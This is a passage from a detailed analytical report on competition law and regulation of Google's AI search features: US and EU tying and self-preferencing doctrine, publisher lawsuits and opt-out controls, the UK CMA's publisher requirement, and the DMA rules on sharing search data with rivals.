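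Google's share of AI answers is a poor measure of what rivals lose. In Pew's data, 180 of every 1,000 Google searches produced an AI Overview. Suppose people asked chatbots 200 questions over the same period. Google would then have supplied 180 of 380 AI answers, or 47%. But if only 20 of those 180 searchers would otherwise have asked a chatbot, the chatbots lost 20 of the 220 questions they would have received, or 9%. The 200 and the 20 are invented, and a plaintiff would need real figures for both. Pew recorded which links people clicked, so its data can't show how many would have used a chatbot instead.

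A Section 2 claim might fit better than a tying claim. Mehta acknowledged in 2025 that AI Overviews may have strengthened Google's position in search, as MLex reported. A plaintiff would argue that Google uses AI Overviews to protect its search monopoly from chatbots, much as Microsoft protected Windows from rival browsers. But a company may lawfully keep customers by improving its product, so the plaintiff would need to identify a design choice that hinders rivals without improving search. The lack of an off switch is a weak example because it mainly annoys users.

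### AI Mode and Gemini in Search and Chrome

The Gemini app is more plausibly a separate product. In a footnote in *Helena*, Mehta wrote that it "may very well be" one, because Google launched it as a chatbot to compete with ChatGPT and it is not a feature of the results page. But he found that the publishers could not have won by naming it, since they don't buy Gemini. The US District Court for the District of Columbia noted in December 2025 that the government's lawyers had called search and generative AI "different but overlapping products".

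AI Mode is harder to classify. It works like a chatbot, but people reach it through Search and use it to look things up. Google's decision to join AI Mode and AI Overviews into one experience makes them look more like a single product. A court need not treat that as decisive, because the test in *Jefferson Parish* depends on what customers want rather than how the seller arranges its products. Under *Microsoft*, Google would have to explain what users gained from combining the two.

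The main weakness in a tying claim over AI Mode or Gemini is the lack of forcing. A button in Search that leads to either product doesn't make using it a condition of getting results, because people can ignore the button. This kind of promotion is self-preferencing, which US law mostly permits. The tying claim would be stronger if Google sent every query to AI Mode and made people go through it to reach the links.

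A plaintiff challenging Gemini in Chrome would also have to prove that Google has market power in browsers, if Chrome is the product that customers want, but Mehta's rulings concern search and search adverts. Chrome users can open ChatGPT in another tab. Microsoft and Perplexity, which lack Google's power, also combine a browser with an AI assistant.

Google would face more legal risk if, for example, it let Gemini read the page a user has open but blocked rival assistants from doing so. Microsoft lost its Section 2 case because of similar design choices. The government made a similar complaint about Android's AICore, but the evidence didn't support it.

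### Gemini and the Android apps

Contracts with phone makers fit the tying test best. An app store and a chatbot are plainly different products, and manufacturers can choose an assistant separately. Google's market power is also easier to prove here, because a jury found in *Epic v. Google* in 2023 that Google had a monopoly over app distribution on Android and had illegally tied its payment system to the Play Store. If Google refused to license the Play Store to a manufacturer that wouldn't install Gemini, the tie would be explicit.

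The harm to rivals would depend on the contract terms. A manufacturer that must install Gemini can still add ChatGPT, but Mehta found that most manufacturers avoid duplicate apps. A term that reserved the side button or the default assistant for Gemini would harm rivals more, because a phone usually has only one of each.

The *Microsoft* ruling might also help Google less. The D.C. Circuit limited its lenient approach to platform software, meaning programs that other programs run on. A plaintiff could argue that licensing two finished apps together involves no technical integration, so the stricter traditional rule should apply. Google would reply that the court also applied the lenient approach to Microsoft's licences with computer makers.

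The 2025 judgment already bans these conditions in the United States. A tying claim would matter mainly if Google won its appeal, or if a rival sought damages for Google's earlier conduct.

### Improvement or exclusion?

Under the rule of reason, Google would start by arguing that AI answers make search better. When no single page answers a question, the user can get a reply in one step, and the model needs Google's search results to write it. Google would have to show that the combination gives people something they would not get as easily from separate products. The evidence on the quality of the answers is mixed, but Google would not have to prove that they are always right.

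Google can also argue that a free feature excludes no one, because it costs users nothing and blocks no other app. But Internet Explorer was free too, and Microsoft still lost. A price of zero can even make entry harder, since rivals can't undercut it.

Courts have good reason to avoid designing products. Alphabet (2025) told the European Commission that it had made over 40 submissions on how to comply with the EU's self-preferencing rule and that the two sides still disagreed about how search results should look. Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition* notes that generative AI changed the search business while the US court was still considering remedies. An order based on today's results page could easily be out of date by the time an appeal ended. This is a strong argument against telling Google where to put a summary, but a weak one against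 banning a contract term, because the judge wouldn't have to design anything.

The case against integration rests first on Google's access to queries. Google pays Apple and others heavily for searches, but once a query arrives, Google can show its own AI answer at no extra charge. OpenAI has to persuade users to open a different app, or pay for a place on the phone. Google's answer also comes first on the page, and many people read no further. Profits from search adverts can cover the cost of generating it.

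Some economists reply that a monopolist has nothing to gain from tying. Suppose a company can charge $10 for a product that only it sells, while several firms sell a second product at its cost of $4. A customer who wants both will pay at most $14 for the pair. The second product costs $4 to make, so the monopolist earns $10 with or without the tie.

That calculation assumes the $10 is safe. If the second product could one day replace the first, the monopolist can protect the $10 by weakening the firms that sell the second. The same logic applies to Google, although it earns its money from adverts rather than users. Mehta found that chatbots threaten its search business, so Google has a motive to exclude them. But it may not have succeeded, since ChatGPT was still well ahead of Gemini in Comscore's figures.

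### Tying and self-preferencing in EU law

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids dominant companies from abusing their position. The EU test for tying has nearly the same elements as the US test, but EU courts have been more willing to find a violation. In 2007 the EU's General Court upheld a decision that Microsoft had illegally tied Windows Media Player to Windows, even though the player was free and people could install others. Windows Media Player came with almost every new computer, an advantage that rival players could not match by offering downloads.

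A challenge to AI Overviews might therefore get further in Europe, but winning might not help Google's rivals much. Microsoft had to offer a version of Windows without Media Player, and hardly anyone bought it. An optional version of Google Search without AI would please people who don't want AI answers, but it might bring ChatGPT few new users.

The closest European precedent for Gemini on phones is the Android case. In 2018 the European Commission found that Google had tied its Search app and Chrome to the Play Store. The EU's top court upheld a €4.1 billion fine in July 2026, as PYMNTS reported. A contract that added Gemini to the same bundle would raise almost the same issues.

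The *Google Shopping* case goes beyond tying. Google displayed its own shopping comparison service in prominent boxes with pictures, while its algorithms pushed rival comparison sites down the page. In September 2024 the Court of Justice confirmed that this was illegal. According to Wolters Kluwer, the court treated self-preferencing as a separate abuse from denying a rival access. The Commission therefore did not have to prove that rivals could not survive without Google's boxes, or that Google had forced anything on its users. Self-preferencing is illegal only if it departs from normal competition and can restrict competition.

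US law is narrower. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court said that using a monopoly to gain an advantage in a second market is illegal only if the company is dangerously close to monopolising that market too.

| Rule | Separate products or services? | Customer loses a choice? | Proof of harm to competition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US tying, rule of reason | Required | Required | Required |
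| EU tying, Article 102 | Required | Required | Required, but likely harm is enough |
| EU self-preferencing, Article 102 | Required | Not required | Required, but likely harm is enough |
| Digital Markets Act, Article 6(5) | Required | Not required | Not required |

The Commission opened an Article 102 investigation into Google's AI features on 9 December 2025. The investigation mostly concerns the use of publishers' content, but Digital Watch's *Google faces renewed EU scrutiny over AI competition* reports that it also covers whether Google gives its AI services better placement than rival technologies. The Commission does not appear to have announced a decision.

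### The Digital Markets Act decision

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets ongoing duties for very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. Under Article 6(5), a gatekeeper may not rank its own services more favourably than similar services from other companies. On 23 July 2026 the European Commission fined Google €460 million for breaking this rule on Google Search (*Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The rest of the €890 million total concerned the Play Store.

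The decision covers nine services, including shopping, flights, hotels, maps, sports results and browser games such as solitaire. It does not cover AI Overviews or AI Mode, as PPC Land notes in its account of the full text. The Commission said only that it had noted Google's proposals for applying the same principles to the two AI products and that talks would continue. The European Publishers Council's *Leading European Publishers Welcome European Commission's DMA decision Against Google for Self-Preferencing* (2026) welcomes "the application of the non-discriminatory principle" to both, which overstates what the Commission has done so far.

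To decide whether there was a breach, the Commission asked whether Google offered a service distinct from its search engine, whether Google also ranked similar services from other companies, and whether it gave its own more prominence. The Commission considered a service distinct if people could use it to compare offers and start a purchase, or to do something other than search, such as translate a phrase. A service could also be distinct if Google built it from selected sources instead of searching the whole web. The Commission put Google's sports results in this last group because they come mostly from licensed data.

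On that test, an ordinary AI Overview looks like part of the search engine, because Google writes it from pages in its index. The Frankfurt court that dismissed the plastic surgeons' complaint in 2025 reached the same conclusion under Article 6(5), as PPC Land reported. The ruling is a weak precedent, because the judges called the surgeons' arguments on the DMA "disappointingly shallow". AI answers built on Google's own data feeds, like the weather answers that Xu and colleagues found, are closer to the sports results. AI Mode would be even more open to challenge if people used it to compare hotels and start a booking.

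One possible obstacle is that there must be a similar service that Google also ranks. A search for a translation may show links to rival translation sites below Google's own tool, but a search about a rash shows medical websites and probably no link to ChatGPT's answer. The Commission could instead compare the AI Overview with the medical websites, since it doesn't require the two to be substitutes and looks at what each service does. Google would then argue that summarising websites is a different task from publishing one.

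If the Commission applied Article 6(5) to AI answers, it would not have to show that they harmed anyone. Google could comply by giving similar services equal prominence or by no longer displaying its own prominently. For an AI answer, this might mean showing another company's answer beside Google's, or moving Google's down the page.

Google had 60 days to change the nine services, until about 21 September if counted from the date of the decision. It began introducing the changes in Europe that month and warned that they made search worse. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Google made EU search worse, and announced it* that every figure behind the warning came from Google.

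## Can publishers stay in Google Search without feeding its AI answers?

Before 2026, publishers had no practical way to stay in Google Search without feeding its AI answers, because the controls that kept a page out of AI Overviews also damaged its ordinary listing. In June 2026 the UK's competition regulator ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI answers without losing their search links, and Google has begun to introduce a control for this. In the United States, Judge Mehta has dismissed all three publisher lawsuits he has decided on the subject.

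### What each control does

Website owners use a file called robots.txt to list the pages that a named crawler should not fetch. A publisher can block OpenAI's crawlers this way without losing anything on Google. Blocking Googlebot, Google's main crawler, would hurt the publisher much more, because Google uses the pages Googlebot collects for both its search index and its AI answers.

In 2023, Google introduced Google-Extended, a name that site owners can add to robots.txt. Googlebot still fetches their pages, but Google agrees not to use them to train its Gemini models or to ground answers in the Gemini app and Vertex AI, its AI service for businesses. The setting does not affect AI Overviews or AI Mode. In the 2025 remedies hearing, a Google DeepMind executive confirmed that the Search division could still train its own AI on pages that publishers had withheld this way.

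The third control, nosnippet, is an instruction in the page's code for Google to show the link without an extract. It also keeps the page's text out of AI Overviews and AI Mode. Owners can use milder versions to limit the length of the extract or exclude particular passages.

The newest control is a setting in Search Console, Google's dashboard for website owners. Google was testing it in July 2026, according to MediaPost's *Google Gives Publishers Opt-Out For AI* (2026).

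| Control | Keeps a page out of AI Overviews and AI Mode? | Effect on ordinary results |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt block on Googlebot | Yes | Page disappears or shrinks to a bare link |
| Google-Extended | No | None |
| nosnippet | Yes | Link stays but loses its extract |
| Search Console opt-out (2026) | Yes | None, according to Google |

A link without an extract gives people less reason to click, especially when the surrounding links have one. Blocking Googlebot is worse, because other search engines send too few visitors to make up for the loss. In the *Helena* case, the newspaper publishers said Google supplied 95% of all search traffic to news sites. For one of them, Emmerich Newspapers, the next two search engines supplied 0.17% and 0.15%. Singh describes publishers as choosing between a slow death through AI Overviews and a quick one through exclusion from the index.

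### How much traffic do AI answers take?

Published estimates of the loss range from almost nothing to about half, mainly because they measure different things. Singh cites declines of around 25% and around 50%. The first figure comes from Digital Content Next, a trade association of US publishers, which collected data from 19 members in May and June 2025. Most reported that visits from Google had fallen by 1% to 25% from a year earlier, so the figure Singh cites is the top of that range. The median loss was 10%. A year-on-year comparison also reflects changes in the news, in Google's ranking system and in people's habits.

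The second figure comes from Authoritas, a search analytics company, which compared how often people clicked publishers' links with and without an AI Overview on the page. It found that clicks fell by just under half on desktop computers and by less on phones when an AI Overview appeared. These drops apply to searches that show an AI Overview, not to a publisher's total traffic.

Pew's data shows how a large loss on some searches becomes a small one overall. People clicked a link on 15% of visits without an AI Overview and 9% with one (8% on ordinary results and 1% on cited sources). If AI Overviews, which appeared on 18% of searches, caused the whole difference, the average click rate would be:

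0.82 × 15% + 0.18 × 9% ≈ 13.9%

That is a fall of about 7% from the original 15%, which is close to the trade association's median. If AI Overviews appeared on half of all searches, the fall would be 20%. Both estimates are probably too high, since AI Overviews are unlikely to explain the whole difference. A site could still lose far more than average if it mostly answers the kinds of questions that trigger AI Overviews.

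The companies that sued Google reported large drops in traffic or revenue. Chegg, which sells homework help, said visits from non-subscribers were 49% lower in January 2025 than a year earlier. Penske Media said that by the end of 2024, its income from shopping links had fallen by more than a third from its peak. Neither figure isolates the effect of AI Overviews. Chegg, for example, had been losing students to ChatGPT since 2023, before Google launched the feature.

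Google disputes that clicks to websites have generally declined. Elizabeth Reid, its head of Search, wrote in August 2025 that total clicks from Search to websites were "relatively stable" compared with the previous year. She added that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", meaning visits where the person doesn't quickly return to the results. Google also called Pew's method flawed and its queries unrepresentative.

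Reid published no underlying figures, so outsiders can't check her claim. It could be true even if many publishers are losing visitors, because she also wrote that people were moving towards forums, videos and podcasts. More searches could also hide part of the loss. If AI Overviews cut clicks per search by 7% but people searched 2% more, total clicks would fall by only about 5%. Google could settle much of this dispute by publishing click data for comparable searches with and without an AI answer.

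### The opt-out that the US court refused

The US government asked Judge Mehta to make Google let publishers withhold their pages from AI without being punished in Search. In his 2025 remedies opinion for the US District Court for the District of Columbia, he acknowledged that publishers were in a difficult position but refused the request.

An antitrust remedy has to repair the competition that the illegal conduct damaged. Google's treatment of publishers was not part of the violation Mehta had found, and the government had not shown that an opt-out would increase competition in search or search advertising, though it might have helped publishers.

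The best reply is that Google competes with chatbots, and both need content to produce AI answers. If OpenAI pays for articles that publishers must give Google for free to appear in Search, Google's monopoly gives it a cost advantage. That argument needed evidence about what rivals pay and how much those payments hold them back. The publishers who sued separately also struggled to connect their losses with harm to competition.

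### *Helena World Chronicle v. Google*

One plaintiff publishes two news websites in Arkansas, and the other publishes 22 based in Mississippi. They claimed Google had maintained its search monopoly at their expense, was monopolising online news and had forced them to hand over articles for its AI. Mehta dismissed the case on 20 March 2026.

The publishers' claims about the search market failed for lack of antitrust standing. Under US law, a private plaintiff must show that the antitrust violation caused it a loss in the market where competition was restrained. The US District Court for the District of Columbia held that the publishers were at most suppliers to search engines. They had lost readers and licence fees as news businesses, while weak competition among search engines harmed users and rival engines. The publishers also called themselves buyers of search traffic, but they could not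 point to any agreement to buy it.

The online news claim failed because the publishers' estimate of Google's market share was unsound. They put the share at 66% by counting all visits to Google, its chatbot and YouTube as visits to news sites, including visits to watch old music videos on YouTube. Mehta called this inference "utterly fanciful". The publishers had also conceded that it was relatively easy to start an online news site, which made a monopoly harder to prove.

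The tying claim failed even before the publishers tried to refocus it on AI Overviews. Mehta found that the complaint described a single exchange of articles for traffic, in which Google received the supposed tied product.

In a footnote that could complicate future cases, he added that a demand for content harms competition if it keeps the content from rivals. But Bing or DuckDuckGo can still copy an article that Google has copied, so the publishers had not shown that Google's rivals were deprived of any content.

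One of the owners said that his group might appeal, according to the Courier-Herald's *Publishers lose Google case, for now*.

### *Chegg* and *Penske*

Chegg and Penske Media sued Google separately in 2025, alleging reciprocal dealing, a theory that better fitted the exchange between Google and publishers. In reciprocal dealing, a company buys from another only if the other buys from it in return. A dominant company can use such deals to force its terms on a weaker one. The plaintiffs argued that Google gave publishers search traffic only if they supplied content for its AI. PPC Land (2026) reported that Penske said Google had broken the "fundamental fair exchange" on which the open internet depended.

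Google replied that it had no agreement with either company, according to Whitford (2025), in *Penske Media fails to show reciprocal dealing in US AI search case*. Mehta accepted this on 30 September 2026. He found that the plaintiffs merely expected Google to send them visitors if they made their pages freely available. "But an expectation is not an agreement," he wrote, as quoted by Rao (2026), in *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*.

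Mehta dismissed the other antitrust claims as well. Chegg and Penske's antitrust claims "fail to get out of the starting gate", he wrote, as quoted by Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*. The companies said that Google tied search traffic to the supply of content for AI. Singh explains that Mehta rejected this because Google promises no particular amount of traffic, and a page in its index may receive a lot or none. He also dismissed the attempted monopolisation claims because the companies had defined the market too vaguely, and he left their state-law claims undecided, according to 久遠 (2026), in *グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下*.

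Mehta's reasoning on the agreement is sound. Google has never owed websites any visitors, and if every crawled page created a contract, any change in ranking might breach one. But his answer puts publishers in an odd position, because under this theory a supplier can challenge a monopolist's harsh terms only if it signed a contract containing them.

He said the court was not "unsympathetic to the situation publishers now find themselves in", but that Congress or regulators might be better placed to deal with it. There appear to be no reports of an appeal by Chegg or Penske.

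### Google as a buyer of content

Singh argues that the three cases failed because of the theories the plaintiffs chose, and she proposes one that treats Google as a dominant buyer, or monopsonist. Google acquires each page for two uses, search indexing and AI. On this view, Google uses its power over search indexing to get the AI use without paying for it.

This would avoid several of the problems that defeated the publishers. In *Helena*, Mehta accepted that suppliers can have standing when competition is lacking among the companies that buy from them, and gave the example of a cartel of buyers that forces down the price. A monopolisation claim under Section 2 of the Sherman Act can also rest on one company's conduct, so a plaintiff would not have to prove an agreement. If the government sued, as Singh recommends, it would not need to show antitrust injury, because that rule applies only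 to private plaintiffs.

A hypothetical publisher earns $100 from visitors who arrive through Google Search and spends $80 on the articles that attract them. Google's AI answers reduce that income by $15. If the publisher can keep its articles out of those answers only by leaving Search, it stays and earns $85. If it could opt out separately, it would do so unless Google paid it at least $15. If the loss rose to $25, the publisher would earn less than its articles cost and would eventually stop producing them.

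Under this theory, a plaintiff would have to show that Google pays less than it would in a competitive market. That is hard to show for search indexing, because even tiny search engines index pages without paying. It is easier for AI, because many AI developers have bought licences from publishers, as Singh notes. Google is also running a pilot that pays roughly 100 publishers for contributions to its AI products, PYMNTS reported. Those prices are imperfect evidence, since a company may buy a licence partly to avoid a copyright lawsuit.

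Harm to competition is harder to prove. A textbook monopsonist pushes the price down by buying less, but Google copies every useful page it can. The plaintiff would have to show that publishers are producing less as a result, or that rivals suffer because they pay for content that Google gets free. Mehta's footnote in *Helena* suggests that he would want specific evidence of this.

Google's new opt-out also weakens any case about its future conduct, because a publisher that can refuse AI use and keep its links no longer has to choose between the two. The theory therefore looks most useful for Google's conduct between the launch of AI Overviews and the opt-out. A court might find the claim plausible enough to let the parties exchange evidence, which would be further than the three publisher cases got.

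### The European investigation

The European Commission opened case AT.40983 on 9 December 2025. It is examining whether Google uses publishers' pages in AI Overviews and AI Mode without appropriate payment, and whether publishers can refuse without losing access to Search. It is also looking at YouTube, where creators must allow Google to use their videos and Google bars rival AI developers from training on those videos.

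This complaint is stronger under EU law than under US law. Article 102 lists unfair prices and unfair trading conditions as abuses by a dominant company, so the Commission could act against Google for exploiting publishers without proving an agreement or the exclusion of a rival. US law generally lets a lawful monopolist set whatever terms it can get.

The Commission would still have to say what makes a term unfair. A free licence may look unfair when other AI companies pay, but Google can answer that it sends publishers visitors in return. The case has no legal deadline, and the Commission doesn't appear to have announced a decision. If the new opt-out works in Europe, the dispute may shift from whether publishers can refuse to whether Google owes them money.

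### The British requirement

A 2024 act lets the UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), impose rules on a company that it has designated as having "strategic market status" in a digital activity. The CMA does not have to prove that the company has broken any existing law. It designated Google in general search on 10 October 2025, proposed rules for publishers on 28 January 2026 and imposed them on 3 June.

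The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) defines a publisher as anyone who makes content available on the web, so it also protects shops and blogs. Google must give publishers effective controls over the use of their pages in its AI, both inside and outside Search. The controls must cover grounding and training, including fine-tuning (further training for a particular task). Google may not demote a site for using these controls or display the site's ordinary results differently.

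Google must let publishers withhold individual pages and directories from grounding in Search. A newspaper could then keep its investigations out of AI answers but leave its restaurant listings in. Google objected that this would require constant recrawling and give users an inconsistent experience. The CMA had seen no evidence that more crawling was necessary and noted that Google already offered page-level controls for other purposes. Google later accepted that the change was feasible but said it needed nine months, or until about March 2027 if counted from the decision.

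Under the requirement, Google must also explain how it uses publishers' content and give them figures on how people engage with it in AI answers. It must take reasonable steps to attribute the content clearly and accurately, with an obvious way for readers to reach the source.

Publishers didn't get everything they wanted. They can't opt out of AI Overviews while staying in AI Mode, because the CMA thought separate controls would add complexity without enough benefit. Google also doesn't have to remove content it added to a model before the publisher opted out. Google can't get around an opt-out by paying someone else to crawl the site, but it can still use open-source datasets that contain the same pages. The CMA considered making Google run separate crawlers for search and AI, but chose controls instead.

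The biggest omission from the CMA's requirement is payment. Some publishers warned that they could not afford to opt out of AI Overviews because the feature is so prominent, and asked the CMA to bring forward its work on fair terms. The CMA replied that the controls should strengthen publishers' position in negotiations and that it would take further measures if needed. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (2026), a research centre at Georgetown University, had told the CMA that its proposed rules did not address the underlying causes of Google's market power. The criticism is fair, but the CMA can revise the requirement without a new lawsuit.

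### What Google has built so far

Google began introducing the opt-out within days of the decision. Although the CMA's order is British, Google will make the controls available globally, according to Stan's *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (2026). The control was still rolling out on 1 August, according to Southern's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* (2026).

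At first, publishers had to decide whether to stay in Google's AI answers without knowing how many visitors those answers sent them. In June, Southern (2026) noted in *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out* that Google was not yet supplying this click data. Without it, publishers couldn't tell what they would lose by opting out.

Google then started to put Top Stories, its prominent row of news links, inside some AI Overviews. A site that opts out may therefore lose its place there, according to *AI Opt-Out May Cost Sites A Google Top Stories Spot* (Southern, 2026). The British rule protects a site's appearance in results outside AI features, so Google can move a valuable group of links into an AI feature and leave out opted-out sites without clearly breaking the rule. The CMA has said it will watch Google's redesign of Search, and the Top Stories change is a good test of whether the rule's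 wording is strong enough.

Some publishers also can't opt out of AI indexing because of new deals they have signed with Google, according to *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out* (Tobitt, 2026). Such a deal may be sensible if Google pays enough, and an effective right to refuse should raise the price.

For everyone else, opting out alone brings little benefit, because Google can still write the answer from other sites. Suppose one publisher receives half of the clicks on 1,000 searches with an AI Overview. At Pew's click rates, it gets 40 visits from ordinary links and five from citations in the AI Overview. If it opts out and the AI Overview stays, it loses the five citation visits and probably gains nothing. If every publisher opted out and the AI Overview disappeared, it might get 75 visits. Each publisher therefore has a reason to stay in, even if all of them would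 do better leaving together.

Google must send the CMA regular compliance reports. The regulator doesn't appear to have published a finding on whether the new control meets the requirement.

### How opting out could change the answers

The effect on the accuracy of AI answers depends on which publishers withhold their pages. News publishers that depend on adverts and subscriptions have the most to gain from doing so. Companies promoting a product, campaign groups and people spreading propaganda want to be quoted, so they have no reason to withhold theirs. If Google kept answering the same questions from the remaining sites, its sources could become less reliable even with the same technology.

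A publisher's opt-out would hardly matter for many facts, such as the date of an election, because hundreds of other pages contain them. It matters more for original reporting. If the only local newspaper to investigate a hospital opts out, Google can withhold the AI answer or write one from second-hand accounts. Withholding the answer would send readers to the links and might reduce errors. Relying on a blog's summary of the investigation could introduce new errors, and the newspaper's opt-out would not cover the blog.

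Opting out could also make some answers outdated. Google can keep a publisher's old articles in a trained model but can't use new ones for grounding. If no other page covers a recent change, the model may repeat what was true when it was trained.

The right to withdraw content could also improve accuracy. Google told the CMA that it has every incentive to fix systematic factual problems because publishers can withdraw their content if it doesn't. That threat is weak if publishers can't afford to withdraw, but page-level controls would reduce the loss by letting a newspaper withdraw an article that Google keeps misreporting and leave the rest. Google countered that this was not guaranteed to solve systematic problems, and it is probably right about errors that arise when the model misreads good sources. Xu and colleagues found that answers with more credible sources were hardly any more faithful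 to those sources.

No published study appears to have measured these effects yet. Google could test them without showing the test answers to users. It could generate answers to the same questions with and without the pages of publishers that have opted out, then have people who know the subject compare the two sets.

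## What do European and British rules require Google to open to rivals?

From January 2027, Google must give rival search engines and chatbots in the EU anonymised records of how people search. By August 2027, it must also let rival AI assistants use Android functions that only Gemini can fully use today. The European Commission ordered both changes on 16 July 2026 under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), and Google is challenging them in court. In the UK, the competition regulator can write rules for Google's search engine, including its AI answers, but this power does not cover the Gemini app.

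### Duties without a trial

A gatekeeper's duties under the DMA apply whether or not it has abused its position. In an antitrust case, by contrast, the authorities have to prove that a company broke the law before they can make it change. Bruegel (2026), an economic think tank in Brussels, notes that this case-by-case enforcement can take a decade to produce remedies. The Commission designated eight Google services under the DMA in September 2023, including Search, Android and Chrome, and Google has had to comply since 7 March 2024.

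Some DMA duties leave details open. Article 6(11), for example, requires Google to share search data on fair terms but doesn't list every item in the dataset. The Commission can fill such gaps with a specification decision, which sets out exactly what the gatekeeper must do. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) explains that these decisions are binding but don't find a breach or impose a fine. If Google ignored one, the Commission could fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

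The Commission has six months to finish a specification decision, and it met that deadline in both cases. Still, rivals will first receive the new search data almost three years after the duty took effect.

### Which search data, and for whom?

Google already had a data-sharing programme, but hardly anyone used it. It left out any query that fewer than 30 signed-in users had typed in exactly the same words over 13 months, which removed 90% to 100% of unique queries. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) adds that the data was on average four and a half months old when it arrived. A company with European search revenue of €50 million to €500 million would have paid about €3.3 million for one quarter's full data.

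Under the new rules, rivals get a separate record for each search. It contains the query, language, device type and rough location. It also shows the results Google displayed, their positions, which ones the person clicked and how long they looked at them. Google must include searches that produced AI Overviews and the first query of each AI Mode session, but it doesn't have to hand over its algorithms.

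For now, the shared data does not include queries from Gemini. The Commission decided that Gemini is a route into Google Search but left the terms for sharing its data to further talks. Because of this and the limit on AI Mode, rivals will learn little about how people ask follow-up questions.

Google argued that chatbots shouldn't qualify because they are virtual assistants rather than search engines. The Commission disagreed, because a chatbot that looks things up has a search component that retrieves and ranks pages much as an ordinary search engine does. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists the main conditions for applicants:

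- at least 50,000 average monthly users in the EU over the past year
- two consecutive years of offering search in the EU or, for a company less than two years old, more than €50 million in investment
- no EU sanctions, and no control by a country that poses serious cybersecurity or data protection risks

An applicant must also show an independent auditor that it has credible plans to develop its own search engine. A chatbot company that only wants to buy another company's results would therefore struggle to qualify.

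Recipients may use the data to interpret queries, rank pages, decide which pages to index and improve the grounding of a chatbot's answers. They can't use it to train the general-purpose language model behind the chatbot, build advertising profiles or copy Google's results systematically.

The price covers Google's extra costs of preparing and delivering the data, plus a limited return on the capital this requires. Recipients share the common costs equally. If setting up the system cost €12 million and six companies had applied in time, each would pay €2 million, and so would a company that joined later. Google may add a profit margin for very large recipients, such as those worth at least €75 billion, but not for small and medium-sized ones.

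### How Google must anonymise the records

Before sharing a search query, Google has to remove account names, IP addresses, device numbers and the exact time of the search. Software then divides the query into units, treating each name, address, phone number or similar detail as one unit and every other word as its own unit. Google may share the query only if more than 50 signed-in users have included each unit in their searches over 13 months. It also removes unusually long queries.

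Suppose a parent types "ibuprofen drops eight month old fever after vaccine". Few people are likely to have typed those exact words, so Google's old method would have dropped the query. The new method keeps it because each word is common. If the parent adds the child's full name, Google must drop the record unless more than 50 people have searched for that name. According to Rijo, this test removes only 10% to 20% of unique queries.

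To make searchers harder to identify, Google next checks that at least 1,000 signed-in users searched that day in the same language, on the same type of device and in the same region. The regions typically have between 150,000 and 800,000 inhabitants. If there are too few users, Google gives only the country, and if there are still too few, it removes the record. Searches by someone using Finnish on a tablet in Portugal would probably be removed.

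Google may link up to three consecutive queries from the same person when one reworks another. Rivals can then see how people correct a search that didn't work, without getting anyone's search history.

### Could someone still identify the searchers?

Google's main objection is that common words can identify a person when combined. A query that names a village, a job and an illness might point to one resident, even though thousands of people use each word. In April 2026 Google told journalists that, under the Commission's draft rules, its security team had linked queries to named people in less than two hours.

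The Commission replied that Google's examples were hand-picked and often extreme. For its tests, Google had used 10 to 15 engineers, outside experts and a lot of computing power, without the security controls that recipients must have. None of the tests showed that an attacker could find a chosen person, reliably identify random searchers or identify large numbers of people.

Google's tests show that the April draft could expose some people. They are weaker evidence about the final rules, because after the consultation the Commission raised the minimum group size from 50, the figure Google had criticised, to 1,000.

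The Commission's experts tested whether an attacker could work out which queries came from the same person. Linked queries made it possible to identify people in search records that AOL released in 2006, where a user's queries about their health, surname and neighbourhood all carried the same number. In groups of 1,000 queries, attempts to link queries on similar topics succeeded as little as 10% of the time, and attempts to link unrelated queries did hardly better than guessing.

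That evidence has limits too. Google complained that the experts concentrated on English queries from a single day. It also found a mistake in their report, which gave a 20% success rate for very similar queries in groups of 5,000 when the correct figure was about 50%. The Commission called this a clerical error that didn't change the findings.

The Commission accepts that the technical steps leave some risk and relies on contracts to reduce it further. Recipients must keep the data in a separate, secure environment, delete it after 13 months and never try to identify anyone. Auditors check recipients before they receive any data, again within six months and then every year. These rules should restrain a company with a business to lose, but they wouldn't stop a thief who obtained a copy, so users depend on the technical steps and each recipient's security to protect them from theft.

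The Commission and Google also disagree about whose privacy the law protects. If someone searches for a local doctor, the Commission's method protects the person searching but not the doctor. Ordinary EU privacy law still protects the doctor, and whoever receives the data becomes responsible for complying with it. Google's older method tried to remove all personal information from the query, which is partly why so little data was left.

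The number of critical responses to the consultation is weak evidence that independent experts shared Google's concerns. Google contacted more than 60 outside parties about the draft, and at least 30 of them responded. It confirmed to the Commission that it had paid several respondents for taking part. The Commission says it still judged every submission on its merits.

### How the EU and US data duties compare

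The US judgment also makes Google share data with search engines and chatbot companies, but it covers different material.

| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Eligible search engines, including chatbots with search functions | Qualified Competitors, including chatbot companies |
| Data | Daily batches of anonymised queries, results, views and clicks | Details of pages in Google's index, user data behind two Google systems, and live search results |
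| Limits on use | Improving search only; no training of general-purpose models; deletion after 13 months | No resale; no training of models on the live search results |
| Duration | Up to five years for each recipient; Google's duty lasts as long as its designation | Index data once and user data at least twice before the judgment expires in 2032; live results for five years |

The US package is more useful to a company that needs to answer questions now, because it includes Google's own results. The EU package is better for a company that already has an index and wants to keep improving its ranking, because new records arrive every day. But the records are at least seven days old, which limits their value for breaking news.

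A company that qualified for user data in both the EU and the United States couldn't merge the two sets. The EU contract forbids it to match the European records with other datasets, so it would have to process them separately.

### What will Android open to rival assistants?

About 60% of mobile users in the EU have an Android device. They can install ChatGPT or other assistants, but these assistants can't do everything on the phone that Gemini can. Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act requires Google to give rivals free and equally effective access to the features its own services use.

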